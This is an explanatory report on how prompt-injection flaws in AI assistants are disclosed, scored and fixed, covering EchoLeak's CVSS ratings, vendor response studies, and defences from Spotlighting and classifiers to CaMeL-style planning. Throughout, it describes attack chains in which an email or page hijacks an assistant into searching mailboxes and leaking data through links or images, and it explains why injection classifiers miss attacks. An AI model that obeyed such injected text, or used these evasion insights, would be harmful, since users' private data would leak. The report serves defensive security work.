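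Reports can also stall between safety and security teams, as happened at first with the file-upload leak at Anthropic. Describing the model's mistake separately from the product's part in the theft helps. The same attack can be accurately described as "the model obeyed an email", which sounds like a safety issue, and as "the agent could upload the user's files to a stranger's account", which sounds like a security flaw.

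Some reports get no reply, probably in part because maintainers receive so many. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a preprint on how AI is changing vulnerability research, counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Across the programmes they compared, outside maintainers fixed between 5% and 26% of the reports that finders sent in bulk. For carefully selected reports, the range was 58% to 94%. The programmes covered different software and bugs of different severity, so the method of sending can't explain the whole gap. Still, a finder with one well-documented attack has good reason to send it without a batch of untested variations.

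### Severity scores and EchoLeak

Once a vendor accepts a report, it usually rates the flaw, commonly with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a base score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the scorer fills in eight inputs. Four cover whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. Three cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning roughly stolen data, altered data and lost service. The last, Scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable component.

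Two organisations can score the same vulnerability differently. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a single email could make the assistant leak a company's internal data. Microsoft scored it 9.3 (Critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a government catalogue that adds its own ratings to CVE records, scored it 7.5 (High). Six of the eight inputs to the two scores are identical, according to the record at GCVE (2025), another public vulnerability database. Microsoft entered Scope as Changed and Integrity as Low, while NVD entered Scope as Unchanged and Integrity as None.

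The formulas in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* show what each choice contributes. The scorer calculates one number for how easy the attack is and another for its impact. If Scope is Unchanged, the base score is their sum, rounded up to one decimal place. If Scope is Changed, the impact formula differs slightly and the scorer multiplies the sum by 1.08. Both scorers arrived at 3.9 for ease of attack. NVD's impact was 3.6, and 3.6 + 3.9 gives 7.5. Microsoft's was 4.7, and 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) gives 9.3. Changing one input at a time produces the scores in between:

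| Scope | Integrity | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NVD) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

The record contains the scoring inputs but not the scorers' reasons, so any explanation is partly a guess. On Scope, Microsoft may have treated Copilot as one component and the mail and documents it reads as others, each with its own access controls, while NVD may have treated Microsoft 365 Copilot as a single product that leaked its own data. On Integrity, Microsoft perhaps counted the attacker's influence over what Copilot wrote, while NVD perhaps counted only the data theft. Microsoft's reading of Scope seems better, because the damage from an injected assistant comes from everything it is connected to. Microsoft also rated the flaw in its own product as more severe than NVD did.

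Scorers disagree about ordinary software too. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a running comparison of the two organisations' inputs, apparently reported a match of about 82% in July 2025. CVSS version 4.0 replaces Scope with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems, which should make this particular disagreement easier to see.

CVSS also has no input for an injection's success rate, a problem that a clearer Scope would not solve. The *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*, published by FIRST, the non-profit that manages the system, says the base inputs represent qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments, but an injection's success rate can change with the model. The nearest input is attack complexity, which is Low if an attacker can expect repeatable success and High if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's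 control. An injection that works half the time fits neither description well. Both scorers chose Low for EchoLeak. If Microsoft had chosen High and changed nothing else, its score would have fallen from 9.3 to 7.5, a drop as large as the gap between its score and NVD's. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* tells scorers to assume the reasonable worst case, which favours Low, but then an attack that works one time in twenty may get the same score as one that nearly always works.

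The user-interaction input depends on whether asking an assistant for help counts as interaction, which Microsoft's bounty rules left open. Microsoft and NVD both entered None for EchoLeak, although Copilot acted on the email only when its user asked it something. Counting that question as interaction would have lowered Microsoft's score to 8.2. A finder with a similar attack can cite the None rating as precedent.

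CVSS also has optional temporal inputs, where Microsoft recorded an "Official Fix" for EchoLeak. The scale has values for a temporary fix, a workaround and no fix, but none for a change that stops the reported technique while leaving other attacks of the same class possible. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records that another information-disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot received the same inputs, the same 9.3 score and the same "Official Fix" in October 2025. The scores alone don't show whether the later flaw bypassed the earlier fix or was unrelated.

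### CVE identifiers for hosted services

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of which are vendors, issue CVE identifiers such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* give a vendor that is a CNA the first opportunity to assign an identifier to a flaw in its own product and, in practice, the first opportunity to decline to assign one.

For a time, only the provider of a cloud service could assign or request a CVE for it. The current rules drop that restriction and forbid a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to base its decision on whether to assign one solely on the fact that a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. If the vendor declines, another authority with suitable scope can assign the identifier. A flaw in a hosted assistant may still not get a CVE, because the vendor doesn't regard the behaviour as a vulnerability, or because it changes something on its servers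 and nobody pursues an identifier.

When a vendor publishes nothing about a flaw, users may depend on the CVE record to learn of it, as a dispute over a hosted service unrelated to AI suggests. Yuffie (2026) found two flaws in the service and learned in January 2026 that they no longer qualified for CVE tracking, although the vendor had acknowledged them. Yuffie raised the case on a mailing list, where someone replied that the rules allowed the records to stay public with a tag for hosted services. According to Yuffie, the vendor had still not told its users about the flaws, though this is only one side's account.

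Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a security company's post about EchoLeak, notes that Microsoft applied its fixes on its own servers in May 2025 and that customers had to do nothing. The public record followed on 11 June. Without such a record, users don't learn that they were exposed. A company that learns of a leak in its email assistant can search its logs for suspicious messages, ask the vendor whether anyone exploited the flaw, and reconsider which mailboxes the assistant may read. Customers also need a record of past flaws. If a vendor repairs five leaks in a year and publishes none of them, customers can't see that the product keeps failing in the same way, and any statistic based on CVE records will omit all five.

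EchoLeak's record also shows how little a CVE may reveal about a hosted AI product. The record has a one-sentence description, lists no affected version number and doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. It classifies the flaw as improper neutralisation of special elements. That category suits SQL injection, where a program can escape the dangerous characters, but an email in ordinary English has no such characters. More than a year after the fix, the record still included an automated estimate of about a 7% chance of exploitation within the next 30 days. Such an estimate makes more sense for software that some customers have yet to patch.

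### What happened when researchers told 67 vendors

Most evidence about how vendors respond comes from single cases, often chosen because they went badly. Wu and colleagues provide broader evidence because they reported one kind of attack to many vendors.

The researchers began with 14 popular frameworks for building agents and found four that supported email. They also searched GitHub and Hugging Face for email applications and kept the 63 that worked in a test mailbox. In controlled tests on the four frameworks, they tried to achieve four goals, such as stealing private mail or sending phishing messages, on six models, with 20 trials for each combination of goal and model. Of the 480 attacks, 353 succeeded, or 73.5%, with a 95% interval of 69% to 77%. Four standard injection templates from earlier research succeeded in between 4.6% and 8.1% of trials under the same conditions. Each set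 of 20 trials used five different emails on each of the four frameworks, so the 73.5% describes the technique as a whole, whereas OpenAI asks how reliably a finder can repeat one attack on one product.

The researchers then attacked each of the 63 applications through Gmail, running it on each of the six models, and counted the attempts until the first successful theft from the mailbox. The attack eventually succeeded against all 378 combinations, after 1.84 attempts on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model, but attacks on it still needed only 2.40 attempts on average.

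The researchers reported the flaws to the makers of all four frameworks and all 63 applications. Of these 67 vendors, 22 acknowledged the risk. They were all four framework makers and 18 of the application makers. The disclosures led to 16 CVE identifiers. The flaws were still unfixed at publication, so the researchers withheld the identifiers to avoid pointing attackers to the flaws.

The 29% acknowledgement rate for applications may partly reflect who the vendors were. The researchers found the applications through public code repositories, and a project with a few volunteers may have nobody assigned to read security reports. The tally also has no dates, so it doesn't show whether the other 45 vendors had ignored the reports for a year or received them a month earlier. It does show that users aren't necessarily safer yet when a vendor has acknowledged a report or a CVE has been issued.

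### How long ordinary fixes take

Complaints about slow repairs can be judged against fix times elsewhere. The security company Trend Micro runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, reports them to vendors and allows 120 days for a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and measured the time from report to release for the fixed cases. The median stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, but it covered only six weeks and 28 cases. Google's Chrome browser was faster, with a median of 44 days in 2025 for reports from outsiders.

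So fixes for ordinary software normally take three or four months, and a prompt-injection report still open after 60 days isn't unusual. Microsoft had had Måløy's report about Copilot for Word for 144 days, which is longer than any of the annual medians, though half of ordinary fixes also take longer than the median.

The comparison is only rough, because the two kinds of repair have different end points. For ordinary software, the repair time ends when the vendor releases a patch, and the patch usually works. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. For a hosted assistant, the finder may see only the day the reported email stopped working. Treating that day as the fix date makes the vendor look quick, even if the same technique works the following week with another email.

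## What a vendor can change, and what each change covers

An attack technique may still work a week after the fix, depending on whether the vendor changed a single step in the attack chain or redesigned the whole product so that untrusted text has less influence over what the agent does.

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A *probabilistic* defence, such as an injection classifier, makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. A *deterministic* defence guarantees that a particular attack fails whatever the model outputs, usually because ordinary code blocks the action. For example, an email assistant with no function for sending mail can't be made to send any, though an injection could still make it write a false summary. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but says that detecting injections deterministically is still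 an open research problem.

The table lists the main repairs. The times are rough estimates based on the work each change involves, not measurements.

| Link | Repair | Time to ship | Cost in usefulness | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Block the reported phrase or sender | Hours | Blocks some harmless mail | The instance |
| Entry | Mark untrusted text so the model can recognise it | Days to weeks | May lower the quality of answers | Many techniques, each only in part |
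| Hijack | Update an injection classifier | Days | False alarms and some delay | The technique, and others like it |
| Hijack | Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Other behaviour may change too | Techniques similar to the training attacks |
| Access | Narrow the agent's permissions | Days, or longer if customers must label data | The agent can't use the withheld data | Every theft of the withheld data |
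| Exit | Block one exit channel | Days | One feature stops working or does less | That route, whatever the wording |
| Exit | Ask the user to confirm | Days to weeks | Interruptions | The actions behind the prompt, if the user notices |
| All four | Separate planning from reading | Months | Tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text | Every attempt to add a step to the plan |

### Marking untrusted text

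Microsoft's main defence at the entry link, besides carefully written system prompts, is Spotlighting, which changes how outside text looks to the model. It has three modes. In delimiting, the application puts a random marker before and after the text. In datamarking, it inserts a special character throughout the text, for instance between words. In encoding, it converts the text into a standard code such as base64, which the model can decode but looks nothing like the user's request. In each mode, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

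A developer can add Spotlighting without retraining the model. Its three modes, delimiting, datamarking and encoding, differ in how easy they are to implement, how well they prevent injection and how much they affect the model's task. Datamarking and encoding change the passage itself. Delimiting only puts markers around it and is probably the weakest mode, because it resembles the role tags that Ye and colleagues tested, where the style of a passage could outweigh the label around it.

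In an earlier post, Microsoft claimed that Spotlighting reduced the success rate of these attacks from over 20% to below the threshold of detection. That is the developer's own figure, and a test of limited size can miss attacks that rarely succeed. Attackers can also make far more attempts than most tests do. When Microsoft ran a public contest to test injection defences, more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 prompts.

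### Updating a classifier or retraining the model

Prompt Shields, Microsoft's injection classifier, checks text before it can influence the model's output. Microsoft trains it on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear. When the classifier flags something, the application has to block the prompt or take another defensive action. Microsoft also sends the alerts to Defender, its security product, so a company's security team can compare them with other signs of an attack.

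Updating the classifier is a convenient response to a report because the vendor can add the reported technique to the training examples and deploy the new version on its own servers, without changing the assistant. But the classifier may still miss techniques that don't resemble its examples, and making it stricter blocks more legitimate text.

False alarms can stop an agent from completing many of its legitimate tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares several defences on a set of newly generated attacks, 17.5% of which succeeded against an undefended agent. Two detectors, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, each reduced that rate to 7.5%, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with DeBERTa. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, each detector reduced the number of successful attacks from seven to three, which could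 be chance, but the difference in completed tasks is too large to be chance.

Retraining changes the model itself, so it helps in every product that uses that model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for injection defences, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 6.9% against the newer GPT-5.4-mini, both without added defences. The models differ in more than their security training, but a vendor that moves its product to a more resistant model benefits whatever the cause. When the benchmark generated its own attacks, the success rate rose to 8.7% against GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.3% to 1.8% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

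A model trained to resist injections doesn't always do better than an undefended one in tests on new attacks. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses, one that follows an injection and one that ignores it. *The Devil is in the Context* reports that attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against both a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model and the undefended agent. The two probably used different base models, so the result doesn't show that the training had no effect.

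### Narrowing access

An assistant hit by prompt injection can normally reach whatever its user can. Microsoft addresses this with what it calls data governance. A company can put sensitivity labels on its files and use Purview, Microsoft's product for managing data, to control which of them Copilot may use. It can also stop Copilot from summarising files with certain labels. The restriction is deterministic, so if Copilot can't open a salary file, no email can make it leak that file, however the attacker words the email and whichever channel they would use to send the data out.

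The vendor can ship the control, but the customer has to apply the labels, and a confidential file that nobody labelled gets no protection. The control also stops employees from using the assistant on labelled files, which may be the ones they most want help with.

Permissions can also be limited in time. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for developers, recommends giving an agent only the privileges its task needs and removing them after each use. An inbox agent asked to summarise unread mail would get access only to the unread messages. An injection in one of those messages could not reach last year's tax documents, but it could still reach the other unread messages.

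### Blocking known exit channels

Microsoft lists four ways data has left systems like these. A model can produce an image whose web address contains the stolen text, and the user's browser sends that text to the attacker's server when it requests the image. A link works similarly, but the user has to click it. An agent with tools can write the data somewhere the attacker can read it, such as a public code repository. Finally, an agent can leak data one bit at a time through a covert channel if the attacker can observe whether it has called a certain tool.

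Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, reported to Microsoft that data could leak through images, and Microsoft blocked that route deterministically. A product can do this by loading images only from approved addresses. Microsoft says it also looks for variants of each reported problem, and in this case it took similar steps against other routes, including certain untrusted links.

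Microsoft summarises this part of its defence as "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". Blocking outside images, for example, stops every injection from leaking data through them, including injections nobody has written yet, but it doesn't block methods missing from the vendor's list. Covert channels are especially hard to list because almost any visible effect of a tool could become one. Microsoft also says its approach protects against "the general class of issues", but here that means a family of leaks, such as those through links. Untrusted text can still steer the model into harm that doesn't require a leak, such as sending the resignation letter described earlier.

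### What Lockdown Mode switches off

A vendor can close most exits and reopen only those it has examined, so that it doesn't depend on a list of bad ones. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, comes close to this. It first appeared in February 2026 for enterprise and similar plans, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that OpenAI built it for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people don't need it.

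The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists these changes:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; uploads and image generation still work |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users can't let generated code use the network |
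| File downloads for data analysis | Off; ChatGPT can still work on files the user uploads |
| Apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access to outside services and no changes to them, where these conflict with the protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads, sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

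When an agent opens a live page, it sends a request to the site's owner, and the URL can contain stolen data. With cached browsing, ChatGPT reads a copy of the page from inside OpenAI's own network, so the attacker receives nothing. The copy can still contain an injection, which can make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

OpenAI warns that enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques can still expose data. It advises administrators of managed workspaces not to let an app make any change whose result an attacker might see. That would rule out letting an app post comments on a board open to outsiders. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the setting has also had at least one flaw, which OpenAI patched on its servers after a report from Check Point, which sells security products.

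Lockdown Mode covers many attack routes at once, but it removes most of what makes ChatGPT an agent. Users can turn it off for a single chat, and they will be most tempted to when a task needs live web pages or connected apps, which is also when an injection could do the most damage.

### Asking the user

Where Microsoft can't sufficiently detect or block an attack, it relies on the user's explicit consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Code can guarantee that the user gets this choice, but the user may still choose wrongly.

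Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider user confirmation for an assistant that handles email and calendars. A careful user would catch a message to the wrong recipient but could miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display. Reviewing a draft is fairly easy on a desktop and much harder through a voice interface. Messages inside the company don't leak anything to outsiders, but if they skip confirmation, an attacker might still use the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore an alert.

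Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, warn of confirmation fatigue, where users see so many prompts that they approve them without reading. A vendor that adds a prompt after every report may therefore make its existing prompts less effective. This is one argument for designs that work out which actions need human approval.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

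Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while both it and its defences depend on today's language models. They propose six patterns for more limited agents:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
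|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
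| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any untrusted data arrives | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Influence the step that used the prompt |

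Context minimisation is meant for direct injection, such as a customer trying to talk a sales chatbot into a discount. The other patterns apply to the inbox case. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their manager. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the manager. A malicious calendar invitation can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

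Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason about the security and usefulness of each design case by case. They expect an email assistant to lose little from a fixed plan, because it shouldn't take new instructions from untrusted mail anyway. That is true for a request to summarise the news on a project, but not for "do what my accountant asks in her last email", where the user wants the email to determine the steps.

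### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and also tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL in detail. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

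1. A privileged model, the planner, sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the channel's messages. The planner never sees them.
3. A quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record its source and who may read it.
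5. Before the message goes out, a policy written in code checks the action, its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses it.

If an attacker plants an instruction in the channel to forward the company's files, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only return a value. Planting a false address for Bob works better, because the program then runs as planned and sends the message to the attacker. CaMeL needs the tags to prevent this. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients will refuse to send the message, because the address came from channel messages that others can write. It will refuse Bob's real address for the same reason, unless somebody approves it.

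The tags can also protect confidential data. In the version that Kolluri and colleagues use, each document has a set of permitted readers, and anything derived from two documents gets only the readers they have in common. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a budget, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a contract, then a summary of both has the readers

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}.

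The system can then refuse to send the summary to anyone else, however persuasive the instructions in the email are. This guarantee holds only if the labels and policies are correct and the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy.

### The cost of these guarantees

In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. If the test had about 40 cases, 2.5% is one successful attack. CaMeL guarantees only that the planned steps stay the same and that the policies hold, so the attack may have succeeded through false data inside a permitted step.

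Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, say that deterministic defences reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. They argue that such comparisons are unfair because the defended agent has to finish without human help, while the undefended agent performs risky actions that a real product would ask the user to approve.

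To correct for this, they counted how many tasks an agent can finish without any approvals. Their baseline agent asks for approval before every consequential action. FIDES, an earlier Microsoft design similar to CaMeL, asks only when an action would break a policy. Their own agent, Prudentia, also knows the policies in advance and plans around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the baseline finished 24.3% of tasks without approval, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving each of the ten actions.

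This argument is fair for products that would otherwise constantly ask the user for approval. It is weaker for products that let the agent act without asking, like most of the email applications Wu and colleagues tested, because users of those products experience the guarantee as a loss of function. The zero attack rate on AgentDojo also depends on the assumption that a human would stop any harmful action that reached the approval prompt.

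Hiding text from the planner hinders some tasks much more than others. On WASP, a benchmark in which web agents post comments or upvote posts, between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks hijacked the baseline agent, depending on the model and the website. None hijacked Prudentia, which needed no user approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the baseline. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so the planner doesn't need to see the text. When the next step depends on the text's content, the user has to step in or the task fails.

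### Successors in 2026

Several 2026 designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness. CaMeL checks each action as it happens, so a long task can fail at its final step. CaMeLoT checks the planner's program before anything runs. For example, if a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT can find a path through the program that skips the approval step and return it to the planner for repair. This avoids wasted work, but CaMeL's checks still have to run because some facts emerge only during the task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, notes that developers must first document the format of every tool's output, because the planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen.

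Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because trusted buttons and strangers' text appear in the same picture. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for everything it might encounter. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Injected instructions could not add steps, but a misleading screen could send the agent down the wrong branch. For example, if the plan includes closing any cookie notice, the agent may click an advertisement disguised as one.

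*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes an agent that hides the screen from its planner by default and reveals only the parts that the site's operator controls. When the planner needs a value from a hidden part, a component that hasn't seen the value works out the expected value from trusted sources, and code checks that it matches the one on the screen. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get a value of their choosing accepted. On one benchmark, with one model, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the computer-use version of CaMeL. The design assumes that the user has listed trusted websites and contacts and that none of them has been compromised.

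These are research systems, and a vendor can't adopt one in response to a single report the way it might update a classifier. They matter to someone reporting a flaw mainly because they show that stronger fixes exist and roughly what trade-offs those fixes involve.

### One inbox leak, repaired four ways

Suppose a researcher reports the following leak. A user asks an assistant to summarise their unread mail. One message makes the assistant search the mailbox for an old bank statement and open a link with the account number in its address. The owner of the linked site finds the number in the server's log. The vendor could respond in at least four ways:

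| Repair | What it stops | What stays possible | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the classifier | The reported email and others like it | The same theft, with an email that the classifier misses | Some harmless messages |
| Limit the task to unread mail | Theft of the old statement | Theft of anything in the unread messages, through the same link | Summaries that draw on older mail |
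| Stop the assistant from opening links | Every leak through an opened link | Leaks through other exits, and harm that needs no exit | Summaries of linked pages |
| Fix the plan before reading | The search and the opened link, since neither is in the plan | A false summary, or a harmful link that the user clicks | Tasks whose steps depend on an email |

The classifier update is likely to ship first, but it leaves the assistant able to search the whole mailbox and open any link.

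Limiting a model's access to a mailbox reduces what an attacker can steal but doesn't make the model any harder to hijack. How much the limit helps depends on what the model can still read. If it can read only unread messages and one contains a password-reset code, the attacker may not need the bank statement that the limit protects.

The link rule is stronger than the classifier update because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. It has to cover addresses that the model composes as well as those it finds in emails, because in this attack the model itself adds the account number to the address. If the assistant can still load outside images or send replies, data could leave through those channels instead, and the researcher may soon have to write a second report.

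The fixed plan works well here because a summary requires neither a search nor a link. It helps less if the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, since that plan must include searching the mailbox and sending a message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a malicious sender could then have the assistant look for extra information and hide it in the reply. CaMeL's reader tags could stop this, because the sender isn't a permitted reader of the statement. They would also stop the user from sending the statement to a mortgage adviser until the user adds the adviser as a reader or approves the message.

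## Why a classifier update stops a technique and not the class

A classifier update can stop the bank-statement email. Whether it also stops later attack emails depends mostly on what the classifier learned from the report and how many tries the attacker gets.

### From the report to the new version

Vendors publish little about how they update their own filters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, describe the same kind of work in detail. The team comes from Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, and two universities. They collected web pages that a deployed browser agent had read and trained two small injection detectors on them. For the bank-statement email, an update along these lines would go roughly as follows:

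1. An analyst labels the reported email as an injection and adds it to the training examples.
2. The vendor generates variants, for instance by having a language model reword the instruction, translate it or move it to another part of the message.
3. The vendor adds harmless messages for contrast. Chen and colleagues gave every attacked page a clean twin that differed only in lacking the injection, so the detector couldn't do well just by learning that forum pages are suspicious.
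4. Training adjusts the classifier until injections score high and harmless text scores low. Chen and colleagues also penalised the detector whenever an attacked page failed to outscore its twin by a set margin.
5. Someone chooses the threshold above which the product blocks a message.
6. The vendor tests the new version on examples it kept out of training, then installs it on its servers.

OpenAI retrains the Atlas agent in a similar loop. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, the company also uses the attacks it finds to strengthen the monitoring around the agent.

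Lowering the threshold in step 5 catches more attacks but raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags. Chen and colleagues asked 16 existing models to classify 18,350 pages, half of them attacked. Based on their accuracy figures, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacked pages in HTML form and wrongly flagged 14% of the clean ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and wrongly flagged 4%. These are two different models, but a vendor faces much the same choice when it moves the threshold of one classifier. The team's own detector did better than both, catching 98% and wrongly flagging 1.35%, but it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test.

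The update changes only the scores the classifier gives incoming text. An email that scores below the threshold still reaches an assistant that is as easy to hijack as before, with the same access and the same ways to send data out. Making the assistant better at recognising attacks wouldn't necessarily help either. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify a page and, in a separate run, carry out a task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack in the other run.

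### What the classifier learns from its examples

A classifier can score well on its test by learning what the examples look like, without learning what makes them attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. He trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations and first tested them the usual way, on texts from the same datasets. They reached an AUC of 0.996, meaning that a random malicious text outscored a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. He then trained on 17 datasets at a time and tested on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the classifiers ranked about 9% of such pairs wrongly, up from 0.4%.

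Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features Fomin examined were shortcuts that worked only because of particular datasets. For example, if all the office emails in the training data are harmless, the classifier can learn that email formatting means "safe". Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and his data include jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as injections, so the percentages may not apply to a vendor's filter. But a vendor can easily make the same mistake after a bug report. If all the new training examples are based on one researcher's email, the classifier may partly learn that researcher's layout and phrasing.

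*MUZZLE* (2026), which describes an automated tool for finding injections against web agents, tested several published detectors on attacks the tool had found. The detectors did poorly, although their developers had reported near-perfect results for all of them. The 817 attacked pages in the test combined only 31 page states with 79 injection texts, so the test was less varied than the page count suggests.

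Unfamiliar formatting can also cause false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on prompts in new wrappers, such as the structured format in which tools return data. The new wrappers mainly caused detectors to flag more harmless text. A vendor that trains a classifier on emails and then uses it on tool output may therefore block a lot of legitimate work.

### Why some attacks still get through

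Training examples can cover only a small sample of possible attacks. Chen and colleagues sorted their injections into 24 types and 18 positions on the page, which gives 432 combinations before anyone varies the wording. In about a quarter of their page pairs, the injection shared no language with the page around it. A classifier can generalise across many of these differences, but an attacker needs only one version that it misses.

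Some harmful instructions are also worded identically to legitimate ones. "Please send me your latest bank statement" is an ordinary request when it comes from the user's accountant and an attempted theft when it comes from a stranger. A classifier that gets only the text can't tell the two apart. It can do better if the vendor also supplies the user's request and the sender's history, but that wouldn't help if someone had broken into the accountant's account.

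OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likewise says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch well-developed attacks. It compares spotting one to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, resembled a routine work email about a restructuring. In testing, it succeeded half the time with one particular user request. The EchoLeak email also got past Microsoft's injection classifier.

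The classifier may also process different material from the assistant. Chen and colleagues converted each page into HTML, Markdown (a plainer text format) and an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use), and checked that the injection survived in all three. Detection was still 14 to 16 percentage points lower in Markdown for some types of attack, including those that pretend to change the user's preferences, but only about 4 points lower for blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. When the researchers counted an attack as caught if gpt-oss-20b flagged any of the three versions, its detection rate rose from 74% to 88%.

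The gap can be wider in a real agent. A small classifier typically scores each passage as it arrives, while the assistant later interprets that passage together with other documents. An instruction may become apparent only then.

Finally, attackers can test their emails before sending them. Anyone can open an account with the same assistant, send messages to it and see which ones work. The vendor's update makes attackers start again, but they can still use the account to test new emails.

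### False alarms in a million messages

A vendor can't simply lower the threshold until no attacks get through, because harmless messages far outnumber attacks. Suppose an email service processes 1,000,000 messages, of which 10 are attacks. Its classifier detects 95% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is far better than any of the rates above.

- Expected attacks caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
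- Expected false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

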